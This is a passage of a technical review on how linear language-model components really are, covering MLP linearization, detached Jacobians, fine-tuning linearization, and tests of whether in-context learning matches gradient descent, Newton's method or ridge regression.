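The two columns hardly agree. Replacing an MLP that was 96% linear in Llama-160m, which started from a perplexity of about 41, added about one nat to the model's loss. Replacing an MLP that was at most 7% linear in TinyLlama, which started from about 20, added no more than 0.23 nats. Small errors in some outputs evidently affect later layers more than large errors in others. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) gives a more extreme example. In a model with 768-entry activations, keeping only the eight directions that held 95% of the variance raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441.

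Whipp tested whether quadratic terms improve a linear fit by adding a small set of products of input features to the best linear map. Over 36 MLPs, the median gain in explained variance was below 0.01 and the largest was 0.13. The gain didn't depend on how nonlinear the MLP was. Higher-order products, or more of them, might do better.

Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, made similar replacements in six GPT-2 and Pythia models. No single replacement in GPT-2 Large raised perplexity by more than 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the smallest increase was 1.9%, while replacing the first layer's MLP raised perplexity by 513%.

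Most of the degradation came from a minority of positions. Balogh listed the tokens that were processed poorly by a linear replacement in one set of Wikipedia articles, but their degradation in other Wikipedia articles was almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.04). The nonlinearity mattered for the same word in some contexts and not in others. An average score can therefore hide rare, large deviations, and a test on a few typical prompts could easily miss them.

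Balogh also reports that GPT-2 Medium improved after four of its MLPs were made linear, but this version did worse than the ordinary model when both were fine-tuned. Its perplexity fell by 10.2%, and only after fine-tuning, while fine-tuning lowered the ordinary model's perplexity by 14.8%.

A linear fit that works well for one block may fail once other blocks change. *Variance Is Not Importance* reports that linear fits explained 0.17 of the variance for the first block of Mistral 7B and 0.93 for the last. Replacing only the last block with its fit raised perplexity by 1.71. Replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151, and the quality of the fits fell from 0.94 to 0.60. Errors accumulated over the layers, and each replacement also changed the distribution of inputs to the next fit.

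### A different linear map for each input

Freezing every nonlinear factor at its value on one prompt turns the entire model into a linear map for that prompt. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, does this for Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and several other families, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. The procedure extends the frozen attention of Elhage and colleagues to the other components:

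1. Freeze the attention weights and the normalization scales.
2. In each gated MLP, which multiplies $\text{Swish}(Wx)$ by $Zx$, treat the first factor as a constant. Swish is a smooth activation function, $\text{Swish}(z) = z\,\text{sigmoid}(z)$.
3. Differentiate the model's output with respect to each input embedding $x_i$, leaving those constants alone. The resulting matrices $J_i^+$ form the *detached Jacobian*.

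These models have no bias terms in their linear layers, so the output is simply

$$y = \sum_i J_i^+ x_i .$$

On a test prompt, the sum matched the model's real output to about one part in a million in 32-bit arithmetic and one part in a thousand in 16-bit arithmetic.

This accuracy confirms that the freezing works as intended, but it isn't evidence that the model is nearly linear, because for any nonzero input $x$ and any output $y$, the matrix $yx^\top/\lVert x\rVert^2$ maps $x$ exactly to $y$. Golden's matrices are more informative because they come from the model's own weights, but they depend on what one chooses to freeze. Take an MLP that computes $\text{Swish}(a)\cdot b$, with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, so that the output is 1.46. Freezing $\text{Swish}(a)$ gives $b$ a coefficient of 0.73 and $a$ a coefficient of zero. Freezing $b$ and the sigmoid instead gives $a$ a coefficient of 1.46 and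 $b$ a coefficient of zero. Both maps reproduce the output exactly, but they attribute it to different inputs.

A detached Jacobian also differs from the true derivative. At $z = 1$, the sigmoid factor in Swish is 0.731, so the frozen map multiplies $z$ by 0.731 and gives the correct output. The true slope there is 0.928, because the sigmoid also rises with $z$, so the frozen map underestimates the response to a small change in $z$ by about a fifth.

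Golden writes that the detached Jacobian would be extremely different a short distance away in input space, but argues that this matters less for language models because their inputs are discrete tokens. That argument is reasonable for describing a single prediction, but an identity has to predict what happens when the prompt changes. In a few pilot examples, Golden applied matrices from "The Golden Gate" to other prompts and got text about the bridge. The matrices evidently carry information about the topic, though these examples don't measure how accurate the matrices are on a new prompt.

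A detached Jacobian shows how the inputs combine to give the output, but not what the MLPs compute along the way. *Local replacement models* address this by substituting a simpler, more readable component for each MLP, usually a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. They freeze the attention weights and normalization scales at their values on one prompt, then add an *error term* at each layer and position to correct the substitute's error there. With these terms, the replacement model's output on that prompt exactly matches the original model's.

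The match is again exact by construction, because the error term is defined as the difference between the two outputs. Suppose an MLP outputs 5 and its substitute outputs 4.2, so the error term is 0.8. After a change to the prompt, the real MLP outputs 6 and the substitute outputs 4.5. The replacement model still adds 0.8 and gives 5.3, so it predicts a change of 0.3 when the real change is 1. Only a perturbation test can reveal this mismatch. The test changes an activation, runs the original model with nothing frozen, and compares the actual change in output with the change the replacement model predicted. The size of the error terms is also worth reporting, since a replacement model that consists mostly of error terms explains very little.

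Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, make local maps that have to work on new inputs. They study facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". Let $s$ be the vector at the subject's last token in some middle layer, and let $o$ be the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the first token of the answer. For each relation, such as *plays the instrument*, they approximate everything in between by an affine map

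$$o \approx \beta W s + b .$$

The matrix $W$ is the average of the true Jacobians on eight example subjects, and $b$ is the average of what remains of the output after subtracting the Jacobian term. The changes $W$ predicts are too small, so they are multiplied by a constant $\beta$. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, $\beta$ was 2.25, which means the predicted changes had to be more than doubled.

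The main score is *faithfulness*, the share of new subjects for which the affine map and the full model predict the same first token. Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, using only facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of them. For the relation between a company and its CEO, no method they tried exceeded 6%, although GPT-J named 69 CEOs correctly. The maps did better than a linear regression fitted to the same eight examples, so the derivatives added information beyond the examples themselves.

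Matching the top token is a lenient criterion, because the predicted vector can be far off and still rank the right token first. Relations with few possible answers are also easier to guess, so each relation's score should be compared with a random-guess baseline, which Hernandez and colleagues provide. They also run a causal test, in which they invert the map to find a change in $s$ that should produce a different answer, make that change in the full model, and check whether the new answer becomes the top prediction. When they chose settings to do best on the causal test, the top-token and causal scores had a correlation of 0.84 across relations.

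A fit can also lie between local and global. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) fits restricted linear maps from one layer to the next on groups of neighbouring token vectors. Gradually enlarging the neighbourhood would show how quickly a local map stops fitting real data.

### Linearity in the weights

The first-order expansion of Lee and colleagues can also start from a model's pretrained weights $\theta_0$, with $\theta$ for the weights after fine-tuning:

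$$f(\theta; x) \approx f(\theta_0; x) + \nabla_\theta f(\theta_0; x)\,(\theta - \theta_0).$$

If this approximation stays accurate throughout fine-tuning, the tangent kernel stays fixed and the closed-form solution for squared error applies. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) notes that the evidence for this in pretrained language models is empirical. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022), by Malladi and colleagues, extends the infinite-width theory to pretrained models. According to *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), by Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, the 2022 paper proves that transformers can behave this way under certain conditions when the task comes with a meaningful prompt, but its experiments also include cases where they don't.

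There are several ways to test a particular model:

- Fine-tune it normally, put the final weights into the expansion, and divide the error by the change that fine-tuning made to the output. Without the division, a model that barely changed would always pass.
- Train the linearized model separately on the same data and compare it with the fine-tuned one. This includes the effect of early errors on later gradients.
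- Compute the tangent kernel before and after fine-tuning and check whether it has changed.
- Fine-tune two copies on different tasks and add both weight changes to the original model. If the expansion holds, the changes in output add up too. This property is useful for *task arithmetic*, which combines models by adding such weight changes, and *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) describes the linearized regime as central to that field.

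Rahimi Afzal and colleagues trained the two models separately. They used RoBERTa with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small low-rank additions to its weight matrices, and added a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2$ for moving away from the pretrained weights. For squared error, they prove that the distance the weights move by time $t$ is at most a constant times $(1 - e^{-\lambda t})/\lambda$. This bound levels off over time, but would keep growing without the penalty. The table shows the distance moved and the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and linearized models for two tasks, judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and whether a film review is positive (SST-2).

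| Penalty $\lambda$ | CoLA: distance moved | CoLA: KL divergence | SST-2: distance moved | SST-2: KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 1.59 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 2.52 | 0.54 |

The strongest penalty brings the models closest together but lowers accuracy by about five percentage points on CoLA and two on SST-2. On SST-2, going from the weakest penalty to none let the weights move much further yet slightly reduced the divergence, so measuring how far the weights move can't replace measuring the divergence itself.

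The title's claim that linearization explains fine-tuning seems too strong for SST-2. Without a penalty, the average KL divergence from the fine-tuned model to the linearized model was 0.54 nats. Both tasks have only two classes, so the divergence would be 0.49 nats if the fine-tuned model gave one class 95% and the linearized model gave it 50%.

### Borrowing training results from linear networks

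A linearity score measures how close a layer or model is to linear in its inputs, not in its weights, so a high score doesn't justify applying results about how linear networks train to a transformer.

The smallest deep linear network, $y = w_2 w_1 x$, shows the difference. Suppose the inputs have variance 1, the correct slope is 1, and both weights start at the same value. Under continuous gradient descent on half the squared error, the slope $s = w_2 w_1$ follows

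$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2s(1 - s), \qquad\text{and the linearized network follows}\qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = 2s_0(1 - s),$$

where $s_0$ is the starting slope. From $s_0 = 0.01$, the real network reaches a slope of 0.5 at time 2.3, after a slow start and a rapid rise. The linearized network takes until time 34. From $s_0 = 0.9$, the real network halves its remaining error in 0.37 units of time and the linearized one in 0.39. The network is exactly linear in its inputs in both cases, so its linearity score is always 1.

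The example also suggests why fine-tuning is a better candidate for linearization than pretraining, as it often starts close to a solution. If a fine-tuning run passes the tests for linearity in the weights, the closed form to use is that of Lee and colleagues, and the S-shaped curves of Saxe and colleagues shouldn't appear. Those curves need layers that stay linear in their inputs throughout training, which a score measured at the end can't establish. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that average linearity gradually fell during pretraining. During fine-tuning, the score with the residual part removed rose in all 28 combinations of model and task, by 0.004 to 0.38. This score also measures linearity in the inputs, so it could rise even if the weights moved far outside the range where the first-order expansion is accurate.

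### Choosing a test and checking a local map

The choice follows from what the identity predicts. If it predicts one matrix for all inputs, the right test is a global fit to the update alone, solved exactly and scored on held-out tokens, together with the loss after putting the fit into the model. If it predicts a course of training, the test is the expansion in the weights. The gradient-step identity and the path expansion both predict a map that depends on the prompt, so they need a local test, which can go as follows:

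1. Run the model on a prompt. Record the activation $h$ where the map starts and the output where it ends, and compute the map $J$.
2. Take the activation at the same place on a second real prompt, and let $\delta$ be its difference from $h$. For the gradient-step identity, the second prompt should have the same examples and a different query.
3. Add $\alpha\delta$ to $h$, with $\alpha$ rising from 0.01 to 1, and run the rest of the model with nothing frozen. Let $m(\alpha)$ be the change in the output.
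4. Compute the relative error $\lVert m(\alpha) - \alpha J\delta \rVert / \lVert m(\alpha) \rVert$ for each $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ the activation is the one from the second prompt, so this is the distance that matters in practice.
5. Repeat over many pairs of prompts, and with random directions of the same length. Report the worst cases as well as the median, and the largest $\alpha$ at which the error stays below a limit chosen in advance.

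The Swish function at $z = 1$ shows the two patterns to look for:

| Increase in $z$ | Error of the frozen map | Error of the true derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 29% | 10% |

The derivative's error shrinks in proportion to the distance, while the frozen map's error levels off at 21%. An error that stays large as $\alpha$ approaches zero therefore means that the factors held frozen actually respond to the change. The smallest steps need 32-bit arithmetic, because 16-bit rounding errors of one part in a thousand can be as large as the change itself.

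## Testing the predicted gradient step in small trained models

The gradient-step identity is easiest to test in small models trained on regression, because the experimenter can compute the predicted map for every prompt. In the main experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, each task has ten examples, a query and a hidden weight vector drawn from a standard Gaussian. Every input has ten entries drawn uniformly between $-1$ and $1$, and the labels have no noise.

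### One linear attention layer against one gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on 2,048 new tasks per weight update and compared it with one gradient step from zero at the best learning rate. They measured the distance between the two sets of predictions, as well as the distance and cosine similarity between the predictions' derivatives with respect to the query.

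The trained layer reached the same loss as the gradient step, and the two were almost perfectly aligned on all three measures. The matching loss alone rules out least squares. Ten noiseless examples determine ten weights exactly, so least squares would make no error, whereas a single gradient step leaves about half the variance of the labels unexplained.

Least squares was an unlikely alternative, though. Mahankali and colleagues point out that it requires inverting a matrix, which one layer of linear attention can't do. Given their theorem for Gaussian inputs, the experiment mostly tests whether training finds a similar solution for uniform inputs.

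Trained layers didn't always match the predicted gradient step. Layers trained repeatedly on the same 128 tasks didn't align with gradient descent, while layers trained on more than 2,048 tasks aligned almost perfectly. For some random seeds, the loss stayed flat for a long time before dropping to the level of gradient descent, so comparing the two too early would have shown no match.

### Averaging weights, rescaling inputs and repeating the layer

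How much the further checks of von Oswald and colleagues add to this match depends on the architecture.

Von Oswald and colleagues averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones and measured the loss of the result. They first had to rescale the trained weights. Suppose the construction has a query-key product of 1 and an output product of 1, while the trained layer has 4 and 0.25. Both layers compute the same function, but averaging them gives 2.5 and 0.625, which makes the output 1.56 times too large. The researchers therefore divided the trained query-key matrix by the mean of its diagonal and multiplied the output matrix by the same number before averaging. The averaged layer had the same loss as gradient descent.

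For a single linear layer, this result adds little beyond a close match in predictions. If the layer gives the gradient step's prediction on every prompt, the weights that affect the prediction must equal the constructed ones, up to this rescaling. The check mainly guards against a match that holds only on the sampled prompts.

**Changing the input scale.** They also multiplied all the inputs by a number $\alpha$, which was 1 during training. At $\alpha = 2$, the gradient step's squared error is about five times that of always predicting zero, because its learning rate is far too high for inputs of that size. The trained layer got worse in the same way.

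Scaling the inputs by $\alpha$ scales the output of a linear attention layer without biases by $\alpha^3$, whatever its weights are, and does the same to the gradient step's output. The two therefore had to fail in the same way on rescaled inputs, so their shared failures are not the good evidence of a match that they would usually be. The test only becomes informative with several layers, a softmax or layer normalization.

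A better test for one layer draws the inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions. Small errors in the query-key matrix tend to cancel when the inputs average zero, but they add up when all the inputs are positive, as exponential inputs are. The trained layer still behaved much like gradient descent.

The last check is to apply the trained layer up to 50 times in a row. A learning rate $\eta$ tuned for one step can be too large to repeat. With one-dimensional inputs of mean square $s$, each step multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \eta s$. If $\eta s = 2.4$, this factor is $-1.4$ and the error grows. Multiplying each update by a damping factor of 0.75 changes it to $-0.8$, so the error shrinks.

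Without damping, both the trained layer and gradient descent quickly diverged. With a damping factor of 0.75, their losses fell together over all 50 applications. Gradient descent was slightly more robust at other damping strengths, so the two matched best at 0.75.

Applying the layer twice tests weights that the other checks can't. The prediction after one application depends only on how the layer changes the query's last entry. The prediction after the second also depends on how the first application changed the examples, which training didn't directly optimize. A layer that gave the right first prediction but updated the examples wrongly would pass the other checks and fail this one.

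### Deeper models and GD++

Plain gradient descent no longer closely matches trained models with two layers. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a model that applies the same linear attention layer twice, and it had a lower loss than two steps of gradient descent. The model aligned well with those two steps early in training but less well later.

A variant they call GD++ fits much better. At each step it also transforms every input, including the query:

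$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^\top)\,x_j ,$$

where $XX^\top = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ and $\gamma$ is one additional number to fit. A linear attention layer can do this and take a gradient step at the same time, because the transformation is also a sum of inputs weighted by dot products.

Gradient descent is slow when inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The transformation helps by reducing this imbalance, changing each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $XX^\top$ to $\lambda(1 - \gamma\lambda)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, eigenvalues of 1 and 4 become 0.81 and 1.44. Their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8, so a single learning rate suits both directions much better.

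GD++ matched the two-layer model's loss on tasks like those in training and on rescaled ones. Averaging the weights also worked once the construction included the transformation.

For five layers with separate weights, von Oswald and colleagues had to fit a learning rate and a $\gamma$ for each layer, ten numbers in all. The alignment was again almost perfect, with a loss close to zero, but averaging the weights now raised the loss for most seeds. This doesn't refute GD++, because rescaling one layer can be undone in another. Many more combinations of weights can therefore compute the same function in a five-layer network, and the simple correction doesn't cover them. The evidence for five layers thus comes from the network's behaviour and not from its weights.

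The match was also weaker for deep models on inputs far from the training range, and part of the remaining agreement is an artifact of clipping. In models with more than two layers, von Oswald and colleagues clipped all token values to between $-10$ and $10$ after every step, for both the trained model and the reference. Once clipping dominates, both losses level off regardless of the algorithm.

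The number of layers in a model doesn't always equal the number of gradient steps it matches. When inputs and labels came in separate tokens, a two-layer model matched one gradient step and took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before the model's loss fell, the first layer's output became sensitive to the neighbouring token, which suggests that this layer was pairing inputs with labels. Training succeeded only when the first layer used a softmax.

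### When extra parameters stop explaining

A reference method with enough fitted parameters can match any network. For example, if every step of GD++ had free matrices in place of $\eta$ and $\gamma$, it could reproduce almost any linear attention layer, so a match would not show that the layer performs gradient descent.

GD++ with ten fitted numbers is far from that point, since a five-layer model with 11-entry tokens and four square matrices per layer has 2,420 weights. The ten numbers are the same for every prompt, and GD++ with these numbers predicts behaviour on tasks that weren't used to fit them. Plain gradient descent with tuned learning rates did worse, so the improvement comes from the transformation as well as the tuning.

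The weights of the smaller models support this. In a trained model that applies one layer three times, the part of the output matrix that changes the inputs was close to a multiple of the identity, although training could have produced any matrix. The value of $\gamma$ also has an independent explanation. Von Oswald and colleagues read it off the trained weights of two-layer models and found 0.179 for 10 examples and 0.029 for 100, close to but slightly below the values that would best even out the eigenvalues in their approximate analysis.

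Theoretical work also offers some support. According to Mahankali and colleagues, Ahn and colleagues showed that a generalized GD++ corresponds to a critical point of the training loss for linear transformers of any depth. The loss is flat at a critical point, but training need not end there.

In a later experiment, von Oswald and colleagues gave the reference much more freedom. They trained a transformer block, an MLP followed by linear attention, to fit sine waves from ten points. The reference had its own trained MLP and took a gradient step on the MLP's outputs. The two made very similar predictions, but each MLP had 160 hidden units and both started from the same random weights. The result supports the narrower claim that a gradient step can replace the attention layer if the MLP is trained to suit that step. It provides little evidence about which features the MLP computes or why.

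A stricter comparison would give rival methods the same number of fitted parameters as GD++. If a different method with ten fitted parameters matched the five-layer model equally well, the success of GD++ would show only that ten fitted parameters are enough to match the model.

### The best match changes with depth and noise

There are more alternative algorithms to rule out in full transformers, because their MLPs and normalization can perform operations such as division. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained models with softmax, MLPs and layer normalization on regression prompts of 40 examples. They compared each model with several textbook methods using two measures.

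The *squared prediction difference* is the average squared gap between two methods' predictions on new queries. The *implicit linear weight difference* is the squared distance between the reference's weights and $\hat w$, the weights of a linear model fitted to the network's predictions on many queries with the examples held fixed.

The weight difference can miss nonlinearity. If a network predicts $wx + x^2$ and the reference predicts $wx$, the best linear fit to the network on standard Gaussian queries has slope $w$, so the weight difference is zero, while the squared prediction difference is 3. More generally, for a linear reference and standard Gaussian queries,

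$$\text{prediction difference} = \text{weight difference} + \text{mean squared nonlinear part of the network's prediction},$$

before any rescaling for dimension. Reporting both therefore separates a wrong linear map from a failure to be linear at all.

On noiseless eight-dimensional tasks, a 16-layer model's predictions closely matched those of least squares, with a normalized squared difference below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. One gradient step, one pass of stochastic gradient descent and nearest-neighbour methods matched the model's predictions less closely. With fewer than eight examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the model's predictions matched those of the shortest vector, which least squares conventionally selects.

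With noise added, the best match was *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ on large weights. The best-fitting $\lambda$ rose with the noise and was always $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, the value that minimizes the expected error. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the hidden weights.

The best match also changed with depth:

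| Layers | Closest method on noiseless tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 | One gradient step |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Least squares |

For the result in the first row, Akyürek and colleagues note that one gradient step was the closest of the methods they tried but not a good approximation in absolute terms. Some method always ranks first, even when all of them fit poorly, so a ranking needs to be reported with the size of the deviation.

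The predictions of deep models closely match those of ridge regression, but this doesn't show which algorithm the models use. Ridge regression with the right $\lambda$ gives the lowest possible expected error on these tasks, so any sufficiently capable network trained to minimize that error should make similar predictions, whether it uses gradient descent, Newton's method or something else.

Akyürek and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to recover intermediate quantities from the activations. In a model trained on four-dimensional tasks, the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ became recoverable around layer 7 and the least-squares weights around layer 12. Probes did much worse on a control model whose task used the same weights in every prompt. The order fits an algorithm that computes the weights from this sum. But gradient descent, ridge regression and Newton's method all need the sum,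 so finding it doesn't distinguish between them.

### Gradient descent against Newton's method

One can distinguish methods that reach the same answer by comparing how quickly they approach it. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, using 12-layer GPT-2 models on 20-dimensional tasks with up to 40 examples. They froze each trained model and fitted a new linear readout to every layer, which gave one prediction per layer. For each layer, they then found the number of steps at which each reference method best agreed with that layer's prediction.

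Their main rival to gradient descent was the *iterative Newton method*, which improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $A = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ by repeating

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k A M_k ,$$

and predicts with the weights $M_k \sum_i y_i x_i$. Each iteration squares the remaining error. If the error starts at 0.9 of its original size, it goes to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43 and so on, while gradient descent with a factor of 0.9 per step goes to 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66.

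If Newton's method starts from $M_0 = \eta I$, its prediction after $k$ iterations is exactly that of $2^k$ gradient steps with learning rate $\eta$ on the summed loss. Three iterations match 8 gradient steps, six match 64 and nine match 512. Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of $A$, so the correspondence is only approximate in their experiment. A layer's prediction alone therefore can't show which method produced it, and the evidence has to come from how many steps each layer accounts for.

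Between layers 3 and 9, each layer made about as much progress as three iterations of Newton's method. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match each layer grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. With enough steps, gradient descent matched the later layers about as well as Newton's method did, so a comparison of only the best scores across all step counts could have missed the difference.

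Fu and colleagues made the contrast sharper with inputs whose variance was 100 in half the directions and 1 in the other half. They rotated these directions at random for every prompt, so no fixed preconditioner could correct for the unequal variances. The 12-layer model matched about 21 Newton iterations, as it had on ordinary inputs, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to match the model. Even in an idealized prompt with exactly these variances, 12 gradient steps at the best fixed learning rate would remove only 21% of the error in the low-variance directions.

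This is strong evidence against one plain gradient step per layer, but much weaker evidence for Newton's method. BFGS, which gradually builds an estimate of the curvature, also progressed at a similar rate to the layers, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the models approximate *some* second-order method. Limited-memory BFGS and conjugate gradient were slower than the transformer. Fu and colleagues' proof that transformers can run Newton's method uses one layer per iteration and replaces the softmax with ReLU, so it doesn't describe the trained models, which advance by three Newton iterations per layer.

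GD++ would be harder to distinguish from Newton's method than plain gradient descent is, because both GD++ and Newton's method reach high powers of $A$ quickly. Each Newton iteration roughly doubles the highest power and each GD++ transformation triples it, while each step of plain gradient descent adds only one. Fu and colleagues acknowledge later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024) in which a variant of gradient descent mimics Newton's method and reaches second-order rates. The disagreement is therefore partly about names, since a method built from gradient steps can still converge like Newton's method.

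*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) still sums up most earlier work as finding that the solver is basically gradient descent. That is accurate for one linear layer, but deeper models have now been matched to other algorithms too. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) cites results for preconditioned gradient descent, Newton-type methods and, in looped linear transformers, a multistep method whose preconditioning adapts to the data.

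All these comparisons average over random prompts. A harder test is to find prompts that make one method fail and check whether they also make the other fail. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* describes research from 2024 in which such adversarial prompts transferred poorly between transformers and classical algorithms, and also between transformers trained from different random seeds. Models that agree on typical prompts can thus differ greatly on adversarial ones, and no single algorithm could match all the transformers on those prompts.

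### When the tasks share a mean

The experiments above all used hidden weights that average zero over tasks. Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, gave the weights a nonzero mean $w^*$ and found that even a trained linear attention layer then fails to match one gradient step starting from $w^*$. They used ten examples with ten-dimensional Gaussian inputs.

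The experiment shows that linear attention can't match a gradient step that is given the true mean as its starting point. A reference step starting from zero would have been much easier to match.

Adding attention heads lowered the loss substantially up to 11 heads, one more than the number of input dimensions, and hardly at all after that. Xie and colleagues prove that a twelfth head can't lower the best possible loss. The remaining gap grew in proportion to $\lVert w^*\rVert^2$.

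A construction with 11 heads shows why they can help without closing the gap. The layer has no direct access to $w^* \cdot x_q$, but ten heads, one per input dimension, can together compute

$$\frac{1}{10N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_i\rVert^2\,(w^* \cdot x_q),$$

where the average in front is close to 1. The remaining head takes the gradient step from $w^*$. With the best scaling, the random variation in that average adds an error of about $0.02\,\lVert w^*\rVert^2$, compared with $0.52\,\lVert w^*\rVert^2$ for a single step from zero. The trained heads may do something else, but this is enough to explain both a large improvement and a remaining gap.

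Xie and colleagues also state a theorem that, for infinitely long prompts, no nontrivial weights make the gradient of the training loss zero unless $w^*$ is zero, however many heads there are. This seems to conflict with a simple calculation. With infinitely many standard Gaussian inputs, one gradient step from zero with a learning rate of 1 recovers the hidden weights exactly, whatever their mean, so the loss is zero and its gradient must be too. Zhang and colleagues likewise find that the gap disappears as prompts get longer. The measured gap at ten examples doesn't depend on the theorem.

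The proposed repair puts an initial guess $w \cdot x_q$ in the query's last entry and trains $w$ along with the attention weights, which adds only ten parameters. The repaired single-head layer matched the loss of the gradient step from $w^*$ and aligned closely with it on the three measures von Oswald and colleagues used. In a separate test with $w^* = 0$, Xie and colleagues gave the layer wrong guesses, and the gap grew with the square of the error in the guess.

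This repair adds parameters to the network, whereas GD++ adds them to the reference. Its success shows that the original layer lacked a starting prediction, but not that an ordinary transformer supplies one. A full model might get the same starting prediction from an MLP, as in the linear block of Zhang and colleagues, so checking for it would require examining the MLP.

Xie and colleagues also added initial guesses to the prompts of two language models, which then made smaller errors when rating how similar two sentences are. The guesses came from another model and contained information about the answer, so they could have helped regardless of which algorithm the language models use.

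## Comparing predicted and actual updates in pretrained language models

In the regression experiments, researchers can compute the predicted gradient step for every prompt because they chose the inputs, labels and loss. But when a pretrained language model is given, say, film reviews labelled positive or negative, nobody knows which vectors inside the model should count as inputs and labels, or what loss the model would be reducing. As a substitute for the predicted step, researchers have mostly fine-tuned the model itself on the examples and compared the effect with that of putting the same examples in the prompt.

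The best-known test of this kind, *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022), concluded that in-context learning can be understood as "implicit finetuning". Later work found that part of the similarity it measured came from the metric, and that untrained networks do as well as trained ones on one of the two main measures.

### Attention written as a weight change

Dai and colleagues start by dropping the softmax. Let the columns of $X$ be the vectors of the query's own tokens, let the columns $x'_i$ of $X'$ be those of the example tokens, and let $q$ be the query vector at the last position. Linear attention over all the tokens then gives

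$$W_V X (W_K X)^\top q + W_V X' (W_K X')^\top q = (W_{\text{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\, q ,$$

where $W_{\text{ZSL}} = W_V X (W_K X)^\top$ is the matrix that acts on $q$ when the prompt has no examples (*zero-shot learning*), and

$$\Delta W_{\text{ICL}} = \sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^\top .$$

A gradient step also changes a linear layer's weight matrix by a sum of such products, each an error signal times an input. Dai and colleagues therefore call the values $W_V x'_i$ "meta-gradients".

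This result is weaker than the gradient-step identity. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, the values are the prediction errors of a particular linear model under squared error. Here, for any vectors $v_i$ and $k_i$, the sum $\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ is one gradient step on the loss $-\sum_i v_i \cdot W k_i$, with a learning rate of 1. The equation therefore holds even for a network with random weights, and we can't tell from it whether the step helps with the task.

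The softmax also makes the update differ from the linear version's. Suppose the examples receive a share $\lambda$ of the attention, and the layer's other inputs stay the same. If the output is $z$ without examples and would be $u$ from the examples alone, the update is $\lambda(u - z)$. The layer adds $\lambda u$ and removes $\lambda z$, part of its old output, whereas the linear version only adds a term. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that standard attention may be more complex than their relaxed form, so the case for their claim depends on the experiments.

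### The original test

They used two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and six classification datasets. SST-2, SST-5 and MR contain film reviews, Subj asks whether a sentence is subjective, AGNews sorts news by topic, and CB asks whether one statement follows from another. The main comparison has four steps:

1. Run the model on a query without examples, and record the attention output at the last token in every layer, scaled to a standard length.
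2. Put up to 32 labelled examples before the query and record the outputs again.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the same examples in the same order, with one gradient step per example. Run it on the query alone.
4. Subtract the zero-shot output from each of the other two, take the cosine similarity between the two updates, and average over layers and queries.

The result is called SimAOU, for similarity of attention output updates. Fine-tuning changes only the key and value matrices because examples in a prompt directly affect only the keys and values that the query attends to.

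A second measure, SimAM, is the cosine similarity between the attention maps of the in-context model and the fine-tuned one. It uses only the attention scores from the last token to the query's own tokens, leaving out the examples. Because SimAM, unlike SimAOU, compares the scores themselves rather than changes, its reference value is the similarity between the in-context model and the model before fine-tuning.

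| Measure, averaged over six datasets | GPT 1.3B | GPT 2.7B | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimAOU | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random updates |
| SimAM | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to example tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random weights |
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that ICL also makes | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |

These numbers show some similarity, but not enough to support the claim. A rank correlation of 0.193 means the two methods put about 60% of token pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. More than half of the average rise in SimAM comes from AGNews, where it rose from 0.152 to 0.496 in the smaller model. SimAM fell slightly for CB in the larger model.

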